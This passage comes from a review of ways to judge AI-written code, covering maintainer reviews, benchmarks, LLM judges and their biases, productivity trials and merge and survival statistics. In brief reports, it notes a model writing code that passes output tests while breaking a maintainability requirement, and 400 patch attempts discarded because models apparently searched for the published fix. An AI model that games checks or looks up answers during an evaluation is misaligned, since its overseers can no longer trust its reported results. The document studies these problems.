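Except in the first row, passing the tests made little difference to how many problems a patch had. The reviewers guessed that the four passing patches would take 26 minutes each to fix, about a third of the time a maintainer had needed for the whole job.

The finding that people remembered, "None of them were mergeable", is weaker than it sounds. Reviewers accepted none of the four passing patches, but with so small a sample, the true acceptance rate could still be as high as 60%. The reviewers weren't maintainers of the projects, they knew that an AI had written the code, and they didn't grade any human patches as a baseline. They also rejected patches for lacking tests, which maintainers in the 2026 study were told to overlook.

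### Standards for newer models

No one seems to have repeated the maintainer study with 2026 models. The nearest substitutes are benchmarks in which maintainers write down their standards in advance and software checks each new model's code against them.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. More than 20 maintainers wrote 150 tasks for projects they look after, spending over 40 hours on each task. A solution scores zero if it misses any "blocker", a requirement without which the maintainer would refuse to merge. Otherwise, its score depends on less serious matters such as readability. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

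One task is to create a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, and use it for every warning a program prints. Some warnings run over several lines. Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to standard error, where the function also writes. The user sees the same message either way, so a test of the output would pass. But if somebody later changes where `LOG_WARNING()` writes, the first line of each of these warnings will go to the new place and the rest will still go to standard error, so the maintainer made this a blocker.

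Cognition sells a coding agent and keeps FrontierCode's tasks private, so outsiders can't verify much of this. It also states its main accuracy claim in two different ways. In one place it says FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, and in another it says FrontierCode makes 81% fewer classification errors, counting both false positives and false negatives, than other leading benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, Cognition's public leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0.

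In July, Snorkel AI (2026) reported a "tasteful solve rate" for its benchmark Senior SWE-Bench. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each tastefully solved 33 tasks, a rate of 34.7%. Only 13 tasks were solved by all three models, while 55 were solved by at least one. This suggests that when a model fails to write tasteful code for a task, the reason is often the particular attempt or model, and less often that the task is too hard for the models.

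Maintainers' approval also has limits as a standard, because they can tell from reading a patch that it is tidy and plausible, but not how fast it runs. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) timed 30 merged fixes by coding agents that were supposed to make software faster. Eighteen delivered the improvement, while nine showed no significant gain or made the program slower. Tests came with 28 of the merged fixes, but in 17 cases those tests also passed on the old, slow code, so they couldn't show whether the fix had made it faster.

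### Letting users choose between two programs

Reviewing a patch properly takes time and expertise. Preference studies ask for less: users see two pieces of code from different models and pick the one they like better. With enough choices, one can give each model a rating R such that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Two models with equal ratings each win half the time, and a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64% of the comparisons.

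*Copilot Arena* (2025) collected more than 11,000 choices among ten models from programmers working on their own projects. An extension in their code editor offered two completions from different models, and the programmer accepted one or neither. The resulting ranking differed from those of existing benchmarks, and the researchers attribute the difference to the more realistic mix of work. Preferences varied a good deal with the type of task but hardly at all with the programming language.

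A quick choice is weak evidence of correctness, though, because a neat but wrong program such as output C can easily win. *BigCodeArena* (2025) tries to reduce this problem by running both programs, so users can play the game or click through the web page before voting. It collected more than 14,000 conversations, of which about 4,700 ended in a usable preference between two models. Even so, people try only the inputs they think of, and the program they prefer may still not work.

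*Vibe Checker* (2025) examined what people base their choices on when they compare code from different models. It took 30 instructions that programmers typically add to a request, such as a maximum line length or a documentation rule, and paired each with a program that checks whether the code complies. The study added these instructions to existing benchmark tasks and tested 31 models. A combination of test results and compliance matched users' votes in a public arena better than either did alone. On everyday programming tasks, compliance distinguished the models users liked from those they didn't better than correctness did.

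One possible reason is that the leading models all solve most everyday requests, so correctness no longer distinguishes them. If two programs both work, users have to choose between them for other reasons. Preferences are therefore most informative for comparing programs that have already passed good tests, and they are not a substitute for testing.

### How a language model grades code

A language model used to grade code is usually called a judge. Its prompt contains at least the description, the program, and instructions on what to look for and how to answer. The answer may be yes or no, a number on a scale, or a choice between two programs.

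The judge's likely mistakes depend on what else is in the prompt. Given only the description, the judge has to work out what the program does, and it may accept output C because sorting a list and taking the second item from the end is a plausible approach. If it also has the reference solution, it can detect the missing `set`, but, like an overly strict test, it may then reject output D because the reference returns `None` for short lists. The prompt can also include test results. A log showing that C returned 5 for [5, 5, 3] leaves the judge with little to work out, although it still has to decide whether a failed test was fair.

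*ICE-Score* (2023), an early example of review by a language model, gave GPT-3.5 a list of criteria and asked it to grade code from 0 to 4 for usefulness or correctness, with or without a reference. *CodeJudge* (2024) had the model analyse the program in more detail before judging it. In one mode, the model analyses the program step by step, and a second prompt asks it to condense the analysis into yes or no. In the other, it lists the program's faults and sorts them by severity, and the program loses marks for each, so a missing import lowers the score much less than a wrong algorithm does. With *CodeJudge*, a small open model (Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters) gave better verdicts than GPT-3.5 did with *ICE-Score*.

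*CODE-DITING* (2025) trained small judges on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. The 7-billion-parameter version judged code's correctness better than GPT-4o. All three systems are now mainly of historical interest, since current models reason at length before answering without any special training or prompts.

### How often judges agree with tests and people

*CodeJudgeBench* (2025) gives a judge two programs, one known to be good and one known to be bad, and counts how often it picks the good one. Guessing would give 50%. According to *Bias in the Loop* (2026), the benchmark covers writing code, repairing it and writing unit tests, and its evaluation compared 26 judges. Models that reason before answering did much better than the others. Some small reasoning models beat far larger models trained specifically as judges.

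How closely language models agree with people when judging code depends on the task. In *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025), the best models' scores had a correlation of 0.81 with human scores for code translated from one programming language to another, compared with 0.34 for a version of ChrF, a score based on shared characters. For code written from descriptions, the two correlations were much closer, at 0.69 and 0.65.

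Correlations like these are also hard to interpret when the human raters disagree. In *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) re-examined three benchmarks in which several people had rated summaries of code, descriptions of code changes, or the readability of code. These ratings don't concern correctness, but they cover qualities that tests can't measure. Agreement among the raters was often poor. For nearly half of the descriptions of changes, the six raters' grades were at least two points apart on a scale from 0 to 4. Nine students who rated readability had an overall agreement of 0.23, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

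Researchers usually compare a language model's ratings of code with the median of the human ratings, which can make the model look more accurate than it is. Suppose three people rate a piece of code 1, 3 and 5. A model that gives everything a 3 matches the median exactly, while the people who gave 1 and 5 are each 3 points away from the median of the other two people's ratings.

He and colleagues therefore compared each human rater with the median of the other raters and used the result as the standard for the judge. By that standard, the best judge from each of the three original studies did worse than a typical person. GPT-4 had seemed to do better than people on descriptions of code changes where the raters disagreed, but the fairer comparison reduced its lead. On disputed summaries, a person put in the judge's place showed the same apparent advantage as GPT-4-turbo. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini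 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better than the older judges, which is a little surprising given how much better they are at writing code.

Judges do far better when they have firm evidence to compare with. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026), a judge had to decide whether a reported security flaw was the same as a known one. Two security researchers labelled 50 reports without seeing the judge's answers. They agreed with each other on all 50 and with the judge on 48, and in the other two the judge had missed a match. The team then checked every match the judge had accepted in the whole study and found one mistake.

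### Security patches graded by the models that wrote them

*Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, a study by Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet from the password-manager company 1Password, shows how much can depend on such verdicts. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 try to repair six serious flaws that had become public between March and May 2026, including one in Linux and one in Chrome. They deliberately chose flaws whose real fixes were complicated. Each model made 540 attempts at each flaw, under three working arrangements and nine prompts, some of which contained wrong information about the cause or the fix.

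A patch counted as a success only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw and made no erroneous change to how the program behaved. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results for the 6,080 attempts that remained after the team removed 400 in which a model seemed to have looked for the published fix:

| Outcome | Share of patches |
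|---|---|
| Flaw fixed, nothing else harmed | 26.0% |
| Flaw fixed, but the program's behaviour wrongly changed | 20.1% |
| Flaw not fixed, a new one introduced, or both | 53.9% |

The success rate was 31% when the prompt contained carefully checked information and 15% when it contained wrong information. More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were fragile, meaning they blocked the known route to the dangerous code but left that code in place. In the Spring AI library, for instance, user input could reach a component that evaluates expressions without restrictions. The models often neutralized certain characters in the input, but the sound repair is to replace the component with a restricted one.

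The same two models also graded the patches. Each patch was graded by the model that had written it, working in a fresh session, and by the other model, and the published figures average the two grades. Mierczuk and colleagues did this because the models differed systematically in how they graded their own work. People reviewed disagreements between the models, but this couldn't catch mistakes that both models made. Both might miss a subtle hole, or reject a sensible alternative to the official fix. The 26.0% is therefore less reliable than one would expect from 6,080 attempts, and it applies to hard flaws and partly misleading prompts, not to security patches in general.

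1Password published the patches and its software so that others could check them, and updated the paper in October 2026. The company acknowledges criticism that default settings and cost limits may have limited the agents' performance. Anthropic advised 1Password to verify patches by running them instead of inspecting them, and to have human experts do the final review.

### Known biases

Factors unrelated to code quality affect language models' judgments. *CodeJudgeBench* found that swapping the order of the two programs could change a judge's accuracy substantially. For example, a judge might pick the right program 90% of the time when it comes first and 70% when it comes second. Its 80% average would not reveal its bias toward the first program. Judging each pair in both orders and treating a changed answer as a tie removes most of the effect but doubles the computation.

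*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) altered comments, variable names and other superficial features of programs without changing what the programs did. Every language model tested as a judge gave some programs higher or lower marks as a result, even when prompted to write test cases before deciding. *Bias in the Loop* reports that the wording of the prompt, the format of the task and the choice of model can also alter a verdict.

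A judge may also favour code written in its own style, which matters more than ordinary error because it can reverse a ranking. If a share p of a system's programs is correct, and the judge accepts a share s of the correct programs and f of the wrong ones, the system's score will be

score = p × s + (1 − p) × f

A judge with s = 0.9 and f = 0.2 accepts 90% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones. If system X is right 60% of the time and system Y 70%, the judge gives X a score of 62% and Y a score of 69%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 7, but the order stays the same. If the judge instead accepts 40% of X's wrong programs and still 20% of Y's, X's score rises to 70% and X ranks above Y, even though it is right less often.

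Studies of judges also run into this circularity. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *More Effort or a Different Model?*, tested how well AI reviewers spot patches that look right but aren't. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models under test, also wrote the analysis scripts and the first draft. For one research question, it helped classify the reviews and settled disagreements with another Claude model, and no person checked the classifications. Shen and colleagues disclose all this in detail that few papers provide.

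### When a judge is worth using

The formula also offers a way to correct for a judge's errors, as long as they are measured. A team can have people label a sample of each system's programs, estimate s and f from the sample, and solve for p:

p = (score − f) / (s − f)

For system X with the lenient judge, this gives (0.70 − 0.40) / (0.90 − 0.40), or 60%, which is the correct rate. The estimate becomes unreliable as f approaches s, because a judge that accepts wrong programs as often as correct ones provides no information about correctness. The team also has to repeat the labelling for every new system, which reduces the savings.

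Where tests exist, they are normally better than a language-model judge for checking correctness, though a judge can help examine cases in which a test may be unfair. For readability or needless changes, the only alternative to a judge may be people, who are expensive and don't agree with each other either. FrontierCode divides the work along these lines, using tests for behaviour, fixed limits on which files a patch may change and by how much, and a language model for style.

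It also has a model adapt the tests to the code. If a patch uses a different function name or error message from the one the tests expect, a tool called mutagent edits the tests or the program so that they work together, and then runs them. In the Pylint task whose tests import `get_annotation`, such a tool could change the import to `read_annotation`, and the remaining tests would run as usual. Running the code still determines whether a patch passes, but the model could change too much. If it altered the expected result for [5, 5, 3] from 3 to 5, output C would pass.

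## Trials with programmers and records from working use

If benchmark scores predict how useful a model is, programmers should get more done with a higher-scoring model. Researchers have tested this by timing programmers as they work with different tools and by studying records from ordinary work.

### Stronger and weaker assistants

In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 people, most of them students, 35 minutes to solve as many short programming tasks as they could. A control group worked alone. Everyone else used one of seven models, which either completed code as the participant typed or answered questions in a chat window. The models weren't given the task description unless the participant typed it in, because in real work a model doesn't start with a description of what the programmer wants.

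The control group averaged 400 seconds per task. The table lists the models roughly from lowest to highest benchmark score, and its middle column combines the typing and chat versions of each.

| Model | Time per task, compared with no assistant | Typing suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 10 seconds more | 9% |
| CodeLlama 34B | 64 seconds less | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds less | 15% |
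| GPT-4o | 60 seconds less | chat only |

Programmers worked faster with higher-scoring models, but only up to a point. In the chat versions, CodeLlama 34B scored 19% higher than CodeLlama 7B on HumanEval, and its users were about 23% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama 34B, but its users were only 8% faster, with a 95% interval from 11% slower to 25% faster. GPT-4o's users, who joined later and so weren't randomly assigned along with the rest, were no faster than GPT-3.5's. With around 30 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference, and only GPT-3.5's time saving over the control group was significant at the 5% level.

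The models seemed to help least with the kind of problem in HumanEval. People with an assistant were about 26% faster at rearranging data but 11% slower at algorithmic problems, which came from HumanEval. A benchmark supplies a complete description and scores whatever the model returns, but people using an assistant had to explain the problem, read the answer and decide whether to trust it, which can take longer than writing ten lines of code.

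### What an acceptance rate measures

The last column of the table is the acceptance rate, the share of suggestions that programmers keep when they appear. Companies can easily collect it from every user, but in this experiment it was a misleading substitute for timing people. CodeLlama 34B saved programmers about a minute per task, yet they accepted its suggestions less often than those of CodeLlama 7B, which saved them no time. Acceptance rates did track how helpful programmers said the models were.

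Programmers often accept a suggestion just to see it properly laid out, then delete it. They were 3 to 10 times as likely to accept a suggestion they had asked for as one they hadn't, so a company could raise its acceptance rate without changing the model by showing fewer unrequested suggestions. If a programmer accepts output C, the version of "second largest distinct value" that lacks `set`, without noticing the fault, it counts the same as a correct program.

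Mozannar and colleagues therefore also checked whether accepted code remained unaltered after 15, 30 and 60 seconds. CodeLlama 34B and GPT-3.5 did better than CodeLlama 7B on this measure, consistent with the task completion times. Checks within the first minute can detect code that programmers delete immediately, but not code that fails a week later.

### METR's randomized trial

We can learn little about experienced programmers in large projects from short exercises for students. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a trial at METR with 16 developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged over a million lines of code. Each developer listed real issues they wanted to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then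 used a simulated coin flip to allow or forbid AI on each issue. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Because the developers defined each task before the coin flip, they couldn't split the work differently or pick easier jobs once they knew whether AI was allowed. Each developer also worked under both conditions, so neither condition could look better just because it had faster developers.

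Across 246 tasks, allowing AI made the work slower:

| Estimate | Effect of allowing AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% less |
| Forecast by the developers | 24% less |
| Developers' impression afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

For a task that takes an hour without AI, the developers believed they had finished in 48 minutes with AI, but the trial's estimate is 71. The measured times were also self-reported, but the developers recorded them task by task, and screen recordings provided a check on some of them. The developers judged time reasonably well in general, as their forecasts for single tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, but they misjudged the difference AI made, even after weeks of using it.

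Becker and colleagues looked into 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including the size of the projects, the developers' deep knowledge of them and the unreliability of the models. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the models' outputs and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up AI code. With AI they also wrote 47% more lines per hour of forecast work, so a study that measured productivity in lines of code might have reported a large gain.

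The result is solid evidence that those tools didn't speed up those developers much, if at all, in early 2025. The 95% interval runs from 2% to 39% slower, and the estimate depends somewhat on the method. The raw averages differ by 34%, partly because the tasks assigned to AI happened to be slightly harder. Becker and colleagues stress that the trial doesn't show how the tools affect people starting a new project or working in unfamiliar code.

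### Why the repeat went wrong

Random assignment isolates the tool's effect, but the tools have often changed by the time a trial is finished. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer agents, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

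METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half of their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One admitted avoiding issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 without it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI saves 5% of the time on seven and 60% on three. The average saving is 21.5%, but a trial would measure only 5% if the developer withheld those three, even with perfect randomization.

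The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Tasks were also harder to time because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much faster. It is considering remedies including shorter and better-paid experiments, fixed tasks that developers can't choose, and assigning each developer to work either with or without AI for all their tasks. The last would stop developers from withholding tasks, but it would drive away even more of those who dislike working without AI.

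### A company that ordered twice the output

Records of ordinary work avoid the recruitment problem because nobody has to give up AI. METR (2026), in a post about its survey of AI use, describes such evidence as inexpensive to collect and wide-ranging, but usually distorted by selection because people choose whether to use AI and for what.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on unusually good records from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and include logs of which AI tools each developer used each month.

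Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. The team used difference-in-differences to estimate how much of this rise came from AI. They compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI hadn't changed. By this estimate, output rose about 12% when developers first used AI and grew to roughly 1.5 times its original level as they used it more.

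The rest of the doubling occurred at about the same time for everyone, whether or not they used the tools, so the data can't show whether AI caused it. Even the 1.5 figure is uncertain, because two stricter methods gave an average gain of only 14% to 18%, though He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use. Heavy users roughly tripled their output while light users gained nothing, but this difference may arise because busy developers use AI more.

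Programmers don't seem to have met the order for more pull requests by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. The gain was 44% in code bases started since 2022 but a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones, which is reasonably consistent with the slowdown METR found in mature projects.

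The company's records also allow a rough check on whether better models make people more productive. Three Claude models with higher benchmark scores came out during the study, and AI users' output didn't rise significantly more than non-users' after any of them. This is only weak evidence that better models don't help, because by the last release only 36 developers were still working without AI, and a new model could have affected non-users too, for example through automated review.

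### Why a revert rate says little about correctness

The share of the company's pull requests that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, fell slightly while output doubled. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but caution that it doesn't rule out more defects.

People revert faulty code only if they notice the fault. Output C gives the right answer for any list whose largest value appears only once, so it could stay in a product unnoticed for months. Whoever finds the fault will probably add `set` rather than remove the whole function, and that counts as a bug fix rather than a revert. A company can also revert correct code because it has postponed a launch. A revert rate can therefore miss wrong code and count correct code as wrong, as a test can, but it misses far more wrong code than a decent set of tests would.

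The share of pull requests at this company that any human reviewed also fell, from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. With less human review, more faults could get in and fewer people would be able to spot them.

The share of pull requests that are reverts can fall even as the number of reverts rises. By April 2026, according to the model's estimates, AI use had multiplied a developer's pull requests by 1.8 and their reverts by 1.4. A developer who used to make 100 pull requests, including 2 reverts, would then make 180, including 2.8 reverts. The rate would drop from 2% to 1.6%, but the company would undo 40% more changes. Another weakness of the figures for individual developers is that they count the reverts a person writes, so if a colleague undoes a developer's change, the revert goes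 on the colleague's record.

The team also checked whether authors soon had to repair their own AI-written code. In the two weeks after opening a pull request with such code, an author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same code base. But the data didn't record which files each change touched, so a fix might have been unrelated to the earlier code.

### From code written to software released

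Pull requests are an intermediate product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed the work past that stage in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), using public GitHub activity and Microsoft's records of AI use for more than 100,000 developers. They matched each person who adopted a tool with someone who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had AI, and compared what happened next. These are the estimated effects of adopting all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

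| Measure | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Depending on the measure, the productivity gain for the same developers ranges from 30% to more than 1,600%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller gains further down the table to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases, which limits the overall gain however fast the code is written.

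That explanation is plausible, but releases aren't a fixed unit of output either. If developers now put more features into each one, 30% understates the gain. Other changes since the year before could also account for some of the difference, though similar tests on non-AI tools were meant to detect this.

Unlike the company study, this one found that the effects followed the timing of major model launches, which is some evidence that better models raise output. It is less clear whether users benefit. More new apps appeared in most of the four online marketplaces it examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase in any of them. The apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data don't include software that companies build for their own use.

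### Merge rates on public projects

Public projects record whether maintainers accepted the pull requests that AI agents opened themselves. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) reports that projects had merged 71.5% of 33,596 agent pull requests and closed 21.6% without merging, while 6.9% were still open. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) breaks down the same collection by agent. OpenAI's Codex had 82.6% of its pull requests merged, Cursor 65.2%, Claude Code 59.0%, the autonomous agent Devin 53.8% and GitHub Copilot 43.0%.

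These merge rates do not rank the agents by ability. A developer using Codex normally looks over the result before opening a pull request, so much of the bad work is never counted, whereas Copilot's agent opens its pull request first and the developer reviews it there. The rates also depend on the sample. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) cites another study in which projects merged more than 80% of Claude Code's pull requests. Rates also vary by task, with 84% of documentation changes merged, 64% of bug fixes and 55% of performance improvements.

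Comparisons between agents and people can reverse for similar reasons. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examined changes to the files that set up servers and networks. Projects merged 87.4% of pull requests from agents that didn't disclose themselves and 78.9% of those from people, but within the same project, the agents' merge rate was 4 points lower. This can happen if agents are used mostly in projects that accept nearly all pull requests. Suppose one project merges 95% of human and 91% of agent pull requests, and a stricter one merges 60% and 56%. If 90% of the agents' pull requests go to the first project and people's are evenly divided, the agents' overall rate is 87.5% and the human rate is 77.5%. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a comparison that held both the author and the project constant and also found that Claude Code's pull requests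 were merged less often than human ones.

Whether a pull request was merged is also uncertain evidence of its code's quality. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, cite one finding that 61.4% of agent pull requests had no recorded human review and another that only 35.7% of rejected ones showed a clear failure by the agent. According to *Merged, Not Measured*, researchers who read 717 closed agent pull requests found no stated reason for 33% of the rejections. The maintainers in METR's study, who did review every patch, would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the tests.

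### Fixes after the merge

Later bug fixes are a more direct sign of wrong code, if they can be traced to the change that caused the bug. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for fixes to the same files in the 30 days after pull requests were merged. At first, 22.9% of the agents' pull requests seemed to need a fix. The team then used Claude Opus 4.8, checked against human labels, to judge whether each fix repaired the earlier change, and the figure fell to 4.5%. Most of the apparent repairs only happened to touch the same file.

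Over the period with data on both groups, 3.68% of agent pull requests and 2.34% of human ones needed a verified fix. Within the same projects, the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests, with an interval from 1.10 to 2.39. The comparison rests on 74 repaired agent pull requests and 95 human ones, all from the first half of 2025. It also shares a weakness with revert rates, because it counts only faults that somebody found and fixed within a month.

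Other researchers measure survival, which is how long merged lines stay unchanged. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, followed 648,959 lines in 215 projects for at least five months. They found that agent lines were changed somewhat later than human lines in the same projects. The hazard ratio was 0.83, meaning that at any given moment, a still-unchanged agent line was about 17% less likely to be changed than a still-unchanged human line.

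That result depends on giving every pull request equal weight. In the paper's example, one of 100 pull requests adds 10,000 lines that somebody reformats a week later, while the other 99 add 10 lines each that nobody touches. The share of code that changed is 91% if every line counts equally, but 1% if every pull request does. When the team counted every line equally, the difference between agents and people was no longer significant.

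Earlier studies had variously found that AI code lasts longer, that human code does, or that there is no difference. To see how far such choices explain these conflicting results, the same researchers later ran 88 versions of the analysis in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026). Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code in nearly all versions. Devin's code changed sooner in 15 of 22 comparisons across projects when the analysis treated every line as independent. After the analysis accounted for one commit often changing many lines in a project, it did so in only 3, about as many as random labels produced.

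Long survival doesn't prove that code is good, because developers leave bad code alone if nobody uses it and change good code to add features. The reason for a change is therefore more informative than its date. Xia and Miller tracked 182 projects for a year and found that agent and human code changed at similar overall rates, but agent code had a 46% higher rate of corrective changes, such as bug fixes.

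This depends on software that sorts changes by purpose, mainly from the words in their descriptions, and such rules can make serious errors. In their first study, Rahman and colleagues found that a search for "auth", meant to catch security work, also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents often leave, which created a false difference. In their second, keyword rules agreed poorly with human labels, and when the team applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data, the result for corrective changes depended on the sorting method. However, Xia and Miller's sorter agreed closely with a person on 100 changes, and the verified fixes that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues counted show a difference in the same direction. Agent code from this period probably did need more repairs, but the 46% figure is much less certain.

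The extra maintenance also varied by project. The maintenance burden of a project's agent code was about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points of changes that the project merged without review. Projects that skip review may be careless in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that more review would have prevented the repairs.
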